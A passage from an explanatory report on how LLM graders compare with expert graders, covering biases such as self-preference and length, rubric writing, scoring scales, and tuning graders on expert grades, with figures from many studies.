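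In *RealMath-Eval*, by contrast, the exam markers refused credit for steps that students had not written down, while Gemini gave it. Panels have different conventions for how much a reader may fill in, so telling a grader to be stricter or more lenient would fix one case and worsen the other.

Averages can hide these errors because undeserved passes and undeserved fails cancel out. The experts passed 67.7% of proofs. In the table below, some of the rates at which graders failed sound proofs come from Gonzalez and colleagues, and the rest are calculated from their other figures.

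| Grader | Proofs passed | Flawed proofs passed | Sound proofs failed | Wrong verdicts overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 74.1% | 38.0% | 9% | 18% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 72.2% | 39.6% | 12% | 21% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 90.2% | 74.8% | 2% | 26% |

DeepSeek-V3's pass rate was only 4.5 percentage points above the experts', but about one in five of its verdicts was wrong. GPT-5.2 Pro matched the experts most closely across the fields, but it passed 38% of the flawed proofs, and about one in six of the proofs it passed was flawed. It also drafted the rubrics, which the experts then revised, and this may have helped it a little.

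### Taste

Sometimes the experts value something different from the grader, without pointing to an error. *Who Prefers Structured Reasoning?*, a 2026 study, compared two ways of having a language model analyse a collection of documents. One used a single prompt, and the other led the model through several steps, such as bringing out hidden assumptions, looking for what was missing and challenging its own conclusions. The study used 758 documents from machine learning, hand surgery and defence policy.

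Claude Opus 4.6 scored the structured analyses 15.6% to 32.0% higher than the others. Graders based on GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 also scored them higher, by 9.4% to 25.3% and 7.6% to 26.9% respectively. But of four experts who did not know which method had produced which analysis, two preferred the single-prompt version because it was more concrete and factually disciplined. One preferred the structured version for the depth of its inferences, and one saw no meaningful difference.

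The graders gave the structured analyses the most credit for pointing out assumptions. The experts who preferred the simpler version thought many of these assumptions were obvious to anyone in the field. For example, a surgeon learns little from a report stating that recovery depends on the patient doing the exercises, but a model may score this as an insight because the source documents never say it outright. When the researchers removed the scoring criteria and just asked which analysis was better, graders from two model families still chose the structured one 96.2% of the time, so the criteria did not cause the preference.

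Only one of the four experts chose the structured analysis, which would be very unlikely if experts shared the graders' almost unanimous preference for it. But four experts are too few to estimate how often experts in general would prefer either version.

Sometimes graders and people prefer the same thing to very different degrees. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), people preferred a reasoning model's stories 58.0% of the time, while a group of five model graders preferred them 98.3% of the time. Three of the five graders used the same model, Llama 3.1 70B, so they were not independent, but each grader showed the preference separately.

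Automated graders may produce more lopsided win rates than expert readers because a model applies the same taste to every pair of stories. If one set is slightly better by that taste, it wins nearly every comparison, whereas readers with different tastes split their votes. A developer who sees a 98% win rate could easily mistake a modest improvement for a large one.

### When graders agree with one another

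Graders from three model families preferred the structured analyses. They may agree because they all recognise quality, or because they all make the same mistakes. Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*, using questions in Indian languages on health, finance and everyday life. Three people and five models rated each of 1,182 answers. The table shows the average correlation between pairs of raters.

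| Quality rated | Graders with each other | People with each other | Graders with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.21 |
| Hallucinations | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Task quality | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.42 |

On the first two qualities, the graders agreed with one another about as well as people did, but their agreement with people was only 58% and 66% of that level. On task quality, which covers requirements a rater can check, the figure was 88%. Mukherjee and colleagues treat the first two qualities as subjective, although hallucinations may not seem like a matter of opinion.

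The gap appeared in all eight languages, ranging from 0.005 in Telugu to 0.227 in Bengali. In a second dataset, of health advice, models agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.445 but with people at only 0.128. That dataset pools all the human raters, so it's impossible to tell how well they agreed with each other.

A jury of models removes some errors but keeps the ones its members share. If each grader correlates at r with a human reference and graders correlate at ρ with each other, the average of k similar graders correlates with the reference at about:

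r_k = r √k / √(1 + (k − 1)ρ)

On linguistic acceptability, one grader correlates at 0.25 with the average of two people, and the correlation between graders, ρ, is 0.36. By the formula, averaging five graders would raise the correlation with people to 0.36, and averaging an unlimited number would raise it to 0.42. The third person correlates at 0.43 with the other two, so one more person is at least as useful as any number of similar models.

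The actual jury of five reached about 0.38, a little above the formula's prediction. It reached 0.41 on hallucinations, compared with 0.44 for a person, and 0.63 on task quality, compared with 0.55 for a person. Mukherjee and colleagues estimate that no jury of these models, however large, could match a person on either subjective quality. This may be too pessimistic for hallucinations, where the formula gives an unlimited jury 0.49, above the person's 0.44.

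Consistency within a single grader is even weaker evidence. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, had nine people score 300 answers from GPT-2, a very small model, on a scale of 0 to 100. Two small open-weight models, LLaMA-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, scored each answer three times. The people's scores correlated with one another at 0.967 on average, far higher than on most panels of experts, perhaps because GPT-2's bad answers were easy to recognise.

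LLaMA gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of answers, and Qwen did so for 92.3%. But their correlations with the average human score were only 0.275 for LLaMA and 0.340 for Qwen, and their scores were 23 and 10 points too high. The human graders hardly disagreed with one another, so disagreement among them cannot explain these results. Both models are old and small, so the results are weak evidence about the best graders of 2026, but they do show that repeating a grade measures only how stable it is.

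Matching grades can have different reasons behind them, and a builder who compares only the grades would miss this. *Beyond Agreement* (Cotoranu, 2026) compared two cybersecurity experts with two model graders on 71 short explanations. The models' judgements were more alike than the experts', whose justifications varied even when they gave the same rating.

### Self-preference

Models sometimes give their own answers higher grades than experts do. A grader may favour a familiar style, or it may misread a question in the same way when answering and when grading. But a high grade for its own work is not enough to show self-preference, because the work may be good. The grader may also be lenient with everyone. One way to allow for both is to compare its errors on its own answers with its errors on other models' answers:

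S = (G_own − E_own) − (G_other − E_other)

G is the grader's average grade and E is the experts' average grade for the same answers. S is positive if the grader grades its own answers more generously than other answers.

The evidence on self-preference is mixed. Feng and colleagues found that GPT-5.5 strongly preferred its own output, particularly on accuracy and clinical utility. The GDPval grader also agreed less well with experts on work by its own developer's strongest models. In the CFA study, however, GPT-4.1 was harsher on its own essays, marking them 14.1 points below the human, the largest gap for any of the 23 models, compared with about 5 points for the others. S is therefore about −9. GPT-4.1 came 12th on the human's marks but 19th on its own.

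Gonzalez and colleagues tested whether graders favour proofs by models from their own family, adjusting for the quality of the proofs and each grader's general strictness. The effects were negligible, ranging from −0.014 to +0.033 on a scale of 0 to 1. Mukherjee and colleagues also found no detectable effect, though they could test only two model families.

These studies differ in too many ways to show when self-preference occurs. QEDBench gave graders a detailed rubric for each problem, while Feng and colleagues gave them only a one-line question for each quality, which may have left more room for a model's own preferences. But Shetty and colleagues also used a detailed marking scheme and found a large effect in the other direction. A builder therefore has to measure S for each grader, or use a grader from a model family that is not being compared.

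Self-preference is also hard to separate from a preference for short answers in the clinical study. GPT-5.5's answer was the shorter of the two in 83.4% of its comparisons. If GPT-5.5 grades short answers higher regardless of which system wrote them, it will tend to favour its own. Comparing its grades for short answers from different systems would help to separate the two effects.

### Length and formatting

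A long answer may win because it contains more useful information or because it looks thorough. Experts respond to length too. In the clinical study, GPT-5.5's win difference on completeness was +29.2 when its answer was longer and −41.4 when it was shorter. On accuracy, it was +2.1 and −23.2. Ratings of source quality varied less with length, and the best and worst systems were mostly easy to tell apart whatever the length.

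The graders agreed with the physicians most on completeness, where both tended to prefer the longer answer, so some of that agreement may reflect a shared response to length itself. Favoring longer answers is an error only if the grader rewards length more or less than the experts do for the same content.

One simple check is to recalculate the correlation between grader and experts after removing the part that length can account for:

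r_GE·L = (r_GE − r_GL r_EL) / √((1 − r_GL²)(1 − r_EL²))

Here r_GE is the correlation between grader and experts, and r_GL and r_EL are their correlations with length. In Tiwari's study, LLaMA's scores correlated at 0.275 with people's scores and 0.091 with length, while people's scores correlated at 0.159 with length. Adjusting for length lowers LLaMA's correlation with people slightly, to 0.265, and raises Qwen's slightly, from 0.340 to 0.364. Length therefore explains very little of either grader's agreement or disagreement with people. The adjustment assumes a straight-line relationship, so it could miss the effect of length if a grader penalises both very short and very long answers.

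Formatting can have a similar effect. In QEDBench, Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick tended to overrate proofs with more LaTeX, the code mathematicians use to typeset formulas. GPT-5.2 Pro showed no such tendency. Heavy notation can make a bad proof look professional, but the correlations were weak (0.169 for Qwen and 0.157 for Llama), so it explains only a small part of the two models' leniency.

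### Where the gap has narrowed

Graders come closest to experts when the criteria are specific and the grader can check the answer against evidence. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (Huang, Liu et al., 2026) used GPT-5.4-mini to judge formulas that models had proposed to explain scientific data. The grader could run code to test whether a formula met a written requirement, such as staying within physical limits. It also compared formulas with a known equation to see how much of the equation's structure the model had recovered.

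Five experts checked samples of 135 items. The grader's kappa with their majority verdict was 0.82 for scientific validity and 0.84 for structure. A second grader, GPT-4.1, reached 0.77 on whether a model had reproduced a published formula from memory. All three values were within the range of kappas between pairs of experts. Using a majority verdict favours the graders somewhat, but the agreement is still high. In the Indian-language study, the best single grader's scores for task quality were slightly closer to the average of two people's scores than the third person's were.

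Newer or stronger models have narrowed some gaps. In QEDBench, GPT-5.2 Pro passed about half as many flawed proofs as Llama 4 Maverick, and dense notation did not affect its grading. But progress is uneven. GPT-5.2 was much worse than Qwen 3.5 Plus at marking students' work, and GPT-5.5 was worse than the other two graders at ranking clinical systems.

None of the larger comparisons with experts used a grader as recent as GPT-6, so some of the gaps may already be smaller. More capable models should make fewer mathematical errors, but they could still be wrong about how many marks a school deducts for a missing step or which assumptions a surgeon takes for granted.

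## Writing down the experts' standard

In *RealMath-Eval*, an expert marked a student's proof far lower than Gemini did because the expert was applying a rule about early errors that invalidate later work. A model grader can follow such a rule reliably only if somebody writes it down. This is hard because experts can usually recognise good work more easily than they can explain what makes it good, and they often discover what they require only while grading.

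### From graded examples to criteria

A rubric is easier to write from graded answers than from scratch. Suppose five pharmacists have graded 40 chatbot answers to the question about warfarin and ibuprofen. The answers should come from several systems and include good, bad and borderline ones, since a rubric based on one system's answers will mostly cover that system's mistakes. The builder then asks the pharmacists for their reasons, for example by showing them two answers with different grades and asking what the worse one would need to match the better one. If a pharmacist says that an answer is "not safe enough", the builder asks which sentence is unsafe or what is missing.

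Suppose several pharmacists say that the low-graded answers lacked proper safety advice. The criterion might then go through these drafts:

| Draft | What goes wrong when the pharmacists try it |
|---|---|
| Gives proper safety advice | One pharmacist accepts any warning, another wants instructions for an emergency |
| Mentions the risk of bleeding | An answer that calls the risk too small to worry about gets the points |
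| Says when to get help | "See a doctor if you feel unwell" gets the points |
| Tells the patient to get urgent medical help for at least one specific sign of serious bleeding, such as black stools or vomiting blood | The pharmacists agree on nearly every answer |

A grader can check the last draft by pointing to the sentence in the answer that meets it, but this draft is much narrower than the first. An answer could meet it and still give bad advice about doses, so the rest of "proper safety advice" needs its own criteria. Rubrics therefore tend to get longer. Those in *JudgmentBench* have 2 to 26 criteria per task, and those in *Xpertbench* (2026), a benchmark of expert-level tasks, have 15 to 40.

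The points need as much care as the wording. In the warfarin checklist, an answer loses five points for recommending another anti-inflammatory such as naproxen. An answer that met all four positive criteria and then recommended naproxen would get 8 out of 13, the same as the safe reply. Something similar happened in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025), where GPT-4o marked three AI-written judgments from the exam for Poland's public procurement appeals board. It had the exam committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis, but it gave all three between 85 and 90 points out of 100. The committee had given them between 8 and 37 and failed them all for fundamental errors. GPT-4o's marks were similar to the committee's for style and language, but far higher for the use of legal provisions and the flow of the argument.

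Nagl recommends that examiners define such errors in advance, with a fixed deduction or a lower grade. Nobody has tested whether this would have corrected GPT-4o's marks. For the warfarin checklist, the simplest rule is to fail any answer that recommends another anti-inflammatory, whatever its total score.

Totals also cause trouble when there is more than one good answer. Suppose a legal memo can earn four points for deciding whether a contract is valid and six for calculating the damages. If a memo makes a sound argument that the contract is void, the question of damages may never arise. Scoring it four out of ten would punish a defensible answer, but scoring it four out of four would give full marks for less work. Nagl points out that no formula settles this, so an expert has to decide what a comparable performance on the shorter path would be. The rubric should also distinguish between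 "not met" and "not applicable".

The next step is to test the draft on answers that did not influence it. Nagl suggests starting with answers whose results are known in advance. An empty answer or a copy of the question should score close to zero, and the reference answer should score high. Padding a real answer should not raise its score, and removing the decisive reason should lower it.

Experts then apply the rubric to ordinary new answers and give each one an overall grade. If they disagree about whether an answer meets a criterion, its wording is the first thing to check. If they agree on every criterion but the rubric totals rank the answers differently from their overall grades, a criterion is probably missing or the points are wrong.

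### Criteria that change during grading

Writing down a standard usually takes more than one round. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) describes EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria, writes code or prompts to check them, and asks the user to grade some outputs. It then keeps the checks that best match the user's grades. The nine practitioners who tried it needed criteria to grade outputs, but they changed their criteria as they graded, which the paper calls criteria drift. Some criteria also seemed to depend on the outputs people had seen, so they could not have been written in advance.

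A pharmacist grading answers might at first reward any that tell the patient to ask a pharmacist. After 30 answers that end with this advice, the pharmacist may stop giving credit for it, or start marking down answers that offer little else. The first ten grades and the last ten then follow different standards, and a model grader tuned on all of them would learn a mixture of the two. To detect this, the builder can slip a few of the earliest answers back in at the end and see whether their grades change.

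The study was small and its participants were developers, so it shows that drift happens but not how much drift would alter a panel's grades. A builder can allow drift during development and still follow Nagl's advice to fix the rubric before grading starts, so that every answer is graded to the same standard. Drift is useful during development because it brings out requirements that the experts could not have listed. When the experts stop proposing changes, the builder freezes the rubric, gives it a version number and tests it on a fresh sample.

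If someone finds a fault later, Nagl's rule is to issue a new version, record the change and regrade every answer on the criteria that changed. A model grader can do this easily, but the experts' reference grades need updating too. The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* typically took 4.7 minutes to apply a whole rubric. At that speed, three experts who each regraded the same 100 answers in full would spend about 24 hours between them.

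### How much a rubric helps

In an October 2026 review of legal grading, Nagl concludes that a rubric written for the task is the most effective way to increase agreement between model and human graders. The clearest evidence comes from studies that graded the same exams with and without such a rubric. The German studies measured agreement with a weighted kappa, which counts large differences more heavily, and the American study used an ordinary correlation.

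| Exams | Without task-specific material | With it |
|---|---|---|
| German criminal law, 71 scripts | 0.31 | 0.60 |
| German public law, 16 scripts | 0.58 | 0.91 |
| Four American law school finals, 205 scripts | 0.66–0.80 | 0.78–0.93 |

In the German exams, the added material was a scheme for awarding points and a sample solution. The scheme helped GPT-5 more than the solution did, and both together helped most. But the same additions lowered GPT-5.1's agreement, so a builder can't assume a rubric will help every model. The results also come from only sixteen scripts.

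The format of a rubric may matter less than its content. In BenGER, the benchmark of German case solutions, the grader had ten general criteria and a reference solution for each case, but no case-specific rubric. Its grades still correlated at 0.76 with the average of three human graders. Open-weight models that graded German criminal law exams without a sample solution or a rubric had correlations near zero. These models apparently lacked information about the particular case, which either a rubric or a reference solution can supply.

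Nagl develops rubric graders and acknowledges that this may bias the review. Several of the studies also share data, so their evidence is not fully independent.

### Rubrics against comparisons

*JudgmentBench*, published in May 2026, seems to contradict the review. Yang and colleagues took 30 tasks, such as summarising a credit agreement or drafting questions for a client interview, from a collection by Harvey, a legal AI company. For each task, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote many versions at three levels: excellent, good and intermediate. Fifty-one practising lawyers judged the versions. They alternated between scoring a version from each level with Harvey's rubric on one task and comparing three versions in pairs on the next.

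The researchers combined the lawyers' judgements on each task into a ranking of the three levels and measured its rank correlation with the intended order, where 1 is a perfect match.

| | Pairwise comparison | Rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation, all judgements on a task combined | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Individual judgements in the intended order | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Median time per judgement | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

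The rank correlations make the difference look larger than it is for a single judgement. There were about 17 comparisons for each pair of levels on each task. If each is right 67% of the time and the errors are independent, the majority is right about 93% of the time. Pooling modestly accurate judgements can therefore produce an almost perfect ranking, but it can't do the same for a rubric whose criteria barely distinguish the levels. The first row of the table is the relevant one for ranking two systems with hundreds of judgements, and the second is relevant when relying on a single judgement.

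The rubrics did poorly largely because their criteria rarely separated the levels. Yang and colleagues compared versions from different levels on each criterion, and about three quarters of the comparisons were ties. They also examined 84 criteria from five of the rubrics and found that most were meant to assess completeness. Two summaries that list all the required clauses would tie on such criteria, even if one analyses the clauses much better.

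The quality levels are the weakest part of the study. The excellent versions were typically twice as long as the intermediate ones, and picking the longer version would have matched the intended order 99.3% of the time. To test the effect of length, the researchers had the lower-level version rewritten to be longer than the excellent one and showed 300 such pairs to lawyers who had already judged the originals. The share who preferred the excellent version fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

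If being longer helps a version as much as being shorter hurts it, the preference at equal length is the average of these two figures, 57.0%. Only 7 of the original 20 percentage points above chance remain, and the true figure could plausibly be from 1 to 13. The rubric scores were 4 points above chance, but on a different mix of pairs and without adjusting for length, so it is unclear whether comparisons would still have a large advantage if all the versions were equally long. The adjustment may also remove some real differences in quality, because a longer legal analysis may cover more, and the rewritten versions may have been better as well as longer.

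It is also uncertain whose standard the intended order represents. The seven lawyers with at least 20 years of experience followed it in only 55.7% of their comparisons and 50.6% of their rubric judgements. Nagl adds that the prompts raised or lowered every quality together, whereas real answers differ in which issues they cover, and a rubric should be most useful for judging those differences. Yang and colleagues did test mixed profiles, such as strong analysis with poor precision. GPT-5.4 still did better with comparisons than with rubrics, at 58% against 45%, but no lawyers judged these versions.

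All eight model graders followed the intended order more often in comparisons than with the rubric. Claude Opus 4.8 followed it in 89.0% of comparisons, far more often than the lawyers. But a grader could score even higher by looking only at length, so this doesn't show that Claude Opus 4.8 judges legal work better than the lawyers do.

Penalties explain much of GPT-5.4's trouble with the rubric. On average, it gave 9.4 positive points to intermediate work, 9.9 to good work and 10.3 to excellent work, which is the right order. But it also deducted 1.9, 2.3 and 3.0 points respectively, so the totals were 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3. Without the deductions, the share of tasks on which excellent work outscored intermediate work rose from 37% to 83%. Removing the deductions hardly changed the lawyers' scores. A builder should therefore check points and penalties separately, since a grader may find more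 to penalise in a longer answer.

### Using both

A bare preference is hard to defend as a grade because it comes without reasons. The writer of a memo can't learn from it what was missing, and a law firm can't learn whether the better of two memos is good enough to send to a client. An auditor can't check it against a stated standard.

Comparisons also stop saving time as the number of answers grows. At the speeds in *JudgmentBench*, scoring six answers with a rubric would take about 28 minutes, and so would comparing all 15 pairs. For 20 answers, the rubric would take about an hour and a half, while comparing all 190 pairs would take about six hours. Evaluators could save time by comparing fewer pairs, but the ranking would be less certain.

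A sensible compromise is to use comparisons to build and test the rubric. Experts compare pairs of answers and give a reason for each choice, and the builder turns the reasons into criteria. The builder then checks on new pairs whether the answer the experts prefer gets the higher rubric score. If it doesn't, their reason may reveal a missing criterion. At 1.9 minutes each, 50 comparisons would take one expert about 95 minutes, plus the time to write the reasons.

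Yang and colleagues also suggest combining the two methods, though they have not tested this. The evidence for having the model grader itself compare answers with each other using a rubric is less encouraging. In the American law exams, this produced no better agreement with the professors than using the rubric to grade each answer separately.

### Expert or model authors

Rubrics take experts hours to write, so developers increasingly have models write them. In *ResearchQA*, Yifei, Chang and colleagues (2025) tried to get expert knowledge from existing publications. They had GPT-4.1-mini extract questions and criteria from survey articles, in which researchers review the work in their field. This produced 21,400 questions in 75 fields, with 160,000 criteria. One criterion is whether an answer about partial knee replacement mentions that the operation preserves the anterior cruciate ligament.

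Thirty-one experts, nearly all of them doctoral students, reviewed a sample of the criteria and thought that 87% deserved at least a sentence in an answer. Criteria that the model had written without a survey article were less dependable. The experts found 11% of these empty, unclear or wrong, and some referred to papers that do not exist.

The rubrics brought the grader only slightly closer to the experts' preferences. When GPT-4.1-mini only picked the better of two answers, it agreed with the experts 71% of the time. Yifei and colleagues combined its choice with a score of 0 to 4 on each criterion, which raised agreement to 74%. The experts agreed with each other 84% of the time, so the rubrics closed about a quarter of the gap between the grader's agreement with the experts and the experts' agreement with each other.

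This gain is much smaller than the one in the law exams. One possible reason is that the professor who graded an American exam had also written its rubric, so the rubric contained the grader's own priorities. A survey article shows what researchers in a field consider important, but not how a particular expert will weigh a missing fact against a clear explanation.

*ResearchQA* also shows how a checklist can reward length. The researchers normally asked for answers of about 250 words. When they removed this instruction, the average answer from Perplexity's research system grew from 267 to 1,431 words, and its coverage of the criteria rose from 76% to 85%. Some of the extra text was useful, but a rubric that only adds points for content doesn't deduct any when an answer becomes tedious to read. A builder can set a word limit or add a criterion for concision.

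In *GenRubric*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) compared model-written rubrics with expert ones more directly. They took 700 questions on health, finance, law and research that already had expert rubrics, and had eight models answer each one. The same model grader then scored every answer with both the expert rubric and a generated one. The average correlation between the two rankings of the answers was 0.434 when GPT-5.2 wrote the rubrics and 0.406 when Claude Sonnet 4.6 did.

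Chen and colleagues also trained small models to write rubrics without further expert examples. For each question, the model wrote eight rubrics, and another model wrote an answer to suit each one. A rubric earned a higher reward if its answer also scored well on the other seven. A rubric with an important gap should lead to an answer with the same gap, which would then score poorly on the other rubrics. The best of these models reached a correlation of 0.457, compared with 0.178 for an ordinary version of the same size.

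That is a large improvement for a small model, but the generated rubrics still ranked answers quite differently from the expert ones. Even with the best generated rubrics, the chosen answer was one of the expert rubric's top answers only 38% of the time. The method also rewards agreement among rubrics written by the same model, so it can't reveal a requirement that the model always overlooks.

For now, a model is more useful for drafting a rubric than for finalising it. Nagl recommends labelling each criterion in a draft with its source: the task, the reference solution, the examiner's notes or the model's own assumptions. The expert can then concentrate on the assumptions and the point values. Asking a model to expand a finished expert rubric is riskier. In one study that Nagl cites, the model's additions lowered agreement with human graders.

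### Choosing a scale

Once the criteria are settled, the builder has to choose how to score them, most simply with a yes or no. Nagl reports that experts agree almost perfectly on clear yes-or-no criteria and that finer labels usually lower agreement. Some of the higher agreement is only apparent, because two graders can both pass a piece of work that they would have scored differently on a finer scale. "Cites the relevant statute" suits a yes or no, while the persuasiveness of an argument may need several levels.

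In *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested three number ranges for grading. Twelve graduate students and six models graded 150 items from six benchmarks on each range. The researchers averaged the students' grades and the models' grades separately, then compared the two averages using an intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) for absolute agreement.

| Scale | All items | Summaries (SummEval) | Chat answers (MT-Bench) | Similarity of sentences |
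|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 5 | 0.853 | 0.582 | 0.517 | 0.905 |
| 0 to 10 | 0.805 | 0.463 | 0.570 | 0.878 |
| 0 to 100 | 0.840 | 0.567 | 0.470 | 0.928 |

The 0 to 5 scale did best overall, but only slightly better than 0 to 100, and the study used only 25 items from each benchmark. On chat answers, 0 to 10 did best. Graders could also give fractional scores on every scale, so the study provides little evidence about how many steps a scale should have.

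The poor overall result for 0 to 10 may come from a few of the students. The six men agreed less on that scale (ICC 0.836) than on 0 to 5 (ICC 0.904), while agreement among the six women and among the models hardly changed. The 0 to 5 scale is a reasonable default, but the type of task made far more difference than the scale. A builder with time for only one improvement should probably describe what each level means rather than change the numbers.

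Descriptions alone may still leave out how experts use a scale in practice. Rao and Callison-Burch gave three low-priced models written criteria and descriptions of the levels, but no graded examples. On essays by learners of English, the models exactly matched the human label only 14% to 30% of the time, while individual raters matched their colleagues' average 51% of the time. The models graded lower than people on average in six of seven collections with this kind of scale. The researchers suggest that the raters may have followed unwritten conventions. A few graded examples for each level would show these conventions.

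### One criterion at a time

Judging each criterion in a separate request should avoid halo effects, but there is little evidence that it works better than judging the whole rubric at once. Rao and Callison-Burch, who were mainly comparing language models with cheaper classifiers, reached the same conclusions with both methods. In the American law exams, having GPT-5 score each element of the rubric separately did not improve its agreement with the professors.

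Grading each criterion in a separate request multiplies the number of requests by the number of criteria, though Rao and Callison-Burch found that the cost rises far less. A builder can grade a small sample both this way and with all the criteria in one request, then keep the cheaper method if both agree with experts equally well.

Detailed instructions can also make a weak grader worse. In *LLMs as Judges for Domain-Specific Text*, Benzine, Sengupta and colleagues studied a system that writes short reports on oil and gas drilling. The graders compared each report with a reference, using either a simple prompt or eight weighted criteria based on the judgement of expert annotators. Describing the right main operation counted for half the score, and minor details for 6.25%.

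The detailed prompt helped models with at least 70 billion parameters but increased the errors of small ones. The small models could not apply the strict rules on numbers and technical terms, so they made mistakes on individual criteria, which then affected the weighted total. For example, a grader that misreads the abbreviation for lowering equipment into the well may mark the main operation as wrong and take five points off a ten-point score. With a simple prompt, the same misunderstanding might have lowered the score by less.

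Benzine and colleagues also recommend that the model return only its verdicts on the criteria and that a separate program add up the score. Nagl gives the same advice, since language models sometimes add incorrectly. The program can also recalculate every total without a new request to the model if the experts change the weights.

### When the grader ignores the rubric

A grader may have a good rubric and still base its verdict on something else. *DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) compared models' judgements of long research reports with reference judgements and rubrics, and sorted the errors by type. In 63.5% of the errors, the model judged the report on features outside the rubric. Factual mistakes and failures to notice missing or invented sources each accounted for 7.7%.

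One safeguard is to make the grader quote the passage that earns each point. A program can then check that the quotation appears in the answer. If it doesn't, Nagl recommends running the grader again or passing the answer to a person, because the answer should not lose points for the grader's mistake. The program can't check whether the grader has interpreted the passage correctly. An answer might mention black stools only to say that they are nothing to worry about, and it takes a careful reader to notice that it has not met the criterion.

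## Tuning the grader on expert grades

Even a good rubric leaves out some of the conventions experts follow when they grade. An automated grader can learn some of these from answers that experts have graded. Tuning means using such answers to change the grader's prompt or parameters so that its grades come closer to the experts'. The methods differ mainly in how many expert grades they need.

| Method | Grades used | What changes | Who supplied the grades |
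|---|---|---|---|
| Worked examples | 1 to 20 | The prompt | Experts |
| Prompt revision and stored comments | 50 to 540 | The prompt | Mostly experts, sometimes the researchers or other annotators |
| Soft prompt tuning | About 9,600 | A few learned vectors in front of the prompt | Annotators not described as experts |
| Fine-tuning | A handful to 100,000 | The model's parameters | Mostly models, experts in one small study |
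| Reinforcement learning | About 8,500 | The model's parameters | Website visitors |

Real expert grades become scarce towards the bottom of the table, mainly because they are expensive. Each grade takes ten minutes of a clinician's time, which costs nearly $8, so grading 9,600 answers once each would cost about $75,000.

### Worked examples in the prompt

The simplest method is to put a few graded answers in the prompt before the answer to be graded, ideally with the experts' reasons. *Xpertbench* does this with one example per task. Experts score GPT-5's answer and explain their scores, then Gemini 2.5 Pro uses that example to grade other models' answers to the same task. *Xpertbench* reports that this worked clearly better than a prompt without an example. Each task needs one expert review, which can be reused for every model tested later.

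Granqvist, Mercado and Genheden (2026), in *Designing a Robust LLM-Based Evaluation System for Agentic AI in Drug Discovery*, measured the gain with real experts. Five researchers in AI for chemistry graded 30 answers from an assistant used at the drug company AstraZeneca, giving each answer 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of four qualities, such as completeness. Twenty of the answers were available as examples for the grader's prompt, and the final prompt included eight of them. On the other ten answers, Gemini 3.1 Pro's agreement with the experts' majority rose from 0.800 to 0.862, where 1 is a perfect match. Those ten answers received only 40 grades in total, so the gain amounts to five fewer half-point disagreements.

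Examples can also hurt performance. In *MedUPS* (2026), a study of uncommon medical cases, five examples that showed only the answer lowered the accuracy of every model tested, probably because they led the models to reason less before answering. The task was diagnosis, but the same could happen to a grader whose examples show scores without reasons.

Sometimes examples make no useful difference. *Evaluating LLMs as Judges of Counterspeech Quality Against Online Hate Speech* (2026) compared prompts with and without examples. One model's kappa with the experts never exceeded 0.042 on whether a reply to hate speech was suitable, although its kappa with another model reached 0.746. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) used one lawyer's comments as examples and mostly got fair agreement on one of two questions, but 30 documents were too few for a reliable estimate.

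It is also unclear how much graders use what is in the prompt. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) notes that models can treat examples as cues to the available labels and the output format. A builder can check this by swapping the grades on the examples. If the verdicts on new answers stay the same, the grader is not using the experts' grades.

### Revising the prompt from disagreements

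With more grades, a builder can look for patterns in the grader's mistakes and change the instructions. Ragas' *How to Align an LLM as a Judge*, a guide for developers, describes a case with 160 answers to business questions that experts had passed or failed. GPT-4o-mini disagreed with the experts on 39 answers, all of which it passed and they had failed. Many of these answers left out one or two required points, and the grader had also misread abbreviations in the experts' notes. A new prompt explained the abbreviations and told the grader to fail an answer for a single missing point. Agreement rose from 75.6% to 86.9%, but this was measured on the same 160 answers used to revise the prompt, so the gain on new answers could be much smaller.

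In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) tested their grader on citations they had not used to tune it. Their company, Forum AI, grades the sources that chatbots cite when they report news. Experts labelled about 230 citations for tuning, and the developers repeatedly revised the grader where it agreed least with the experts, without changing the experts' standards. On about 150 other citations, the grader reached an F1 score of 0.81 for classifying sources into six types. F1 combines how often the grader's labels are right with how many of the true cases it finds, and 1 is perfect. The experts' agreement with each other was an alpha of 0.83. Alpha and F1 are different measures, so the two figures do not show whether the grader matched an expert.

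A program can also do the revising. Kleinkop, Janusko and colleagues (2026) compared five such methods in *PromptOps*. In the simplest, a strong model reads some of the graded answers and writes twelve new scoring rubrics, six from scratch and six as revisions of the current one. The program tests the twelve new rubrics and the current one on a small set of graded answers and keeps the best. In another method, GEPA, a model reviews the grader's mistakes and proposes changes to the prompt, and the program keeps several prompts that do well on different answers.

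The researchers ran these methods on streams of 500 chatbot replies to shoppers, using the average score of three annotators as the reference. Partway through, they abruptly changed the mix of high- and low-scoring replies. The table shows how much the methods reduced GPT-5.4-nano's error compared with the original prompt, in one of the three kinds of stream.

| Method | Before the change | Just after it | At the end |
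|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the rubric | 58% | −12% | 25% |
| GEPA | 53% | 1% | 16% |
| GEPA, then choosing examples | 51% | 21% | 27% |

Rewriting the rubric gave the largest initial gain of the three methods, but after the change it left the grader's error 12% higher than with no tuning. The new rubrics may have partly captured which scores were common at the time, though Kleinkop and colleagues did not establish this. Retuning restored much of the gain. It worked better when a run of recent errors triggered it than when it followed a fixed schedule, but this requires someone to keep supplying human grades. No method was best for both models in the study.

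### Storing the experts' comments

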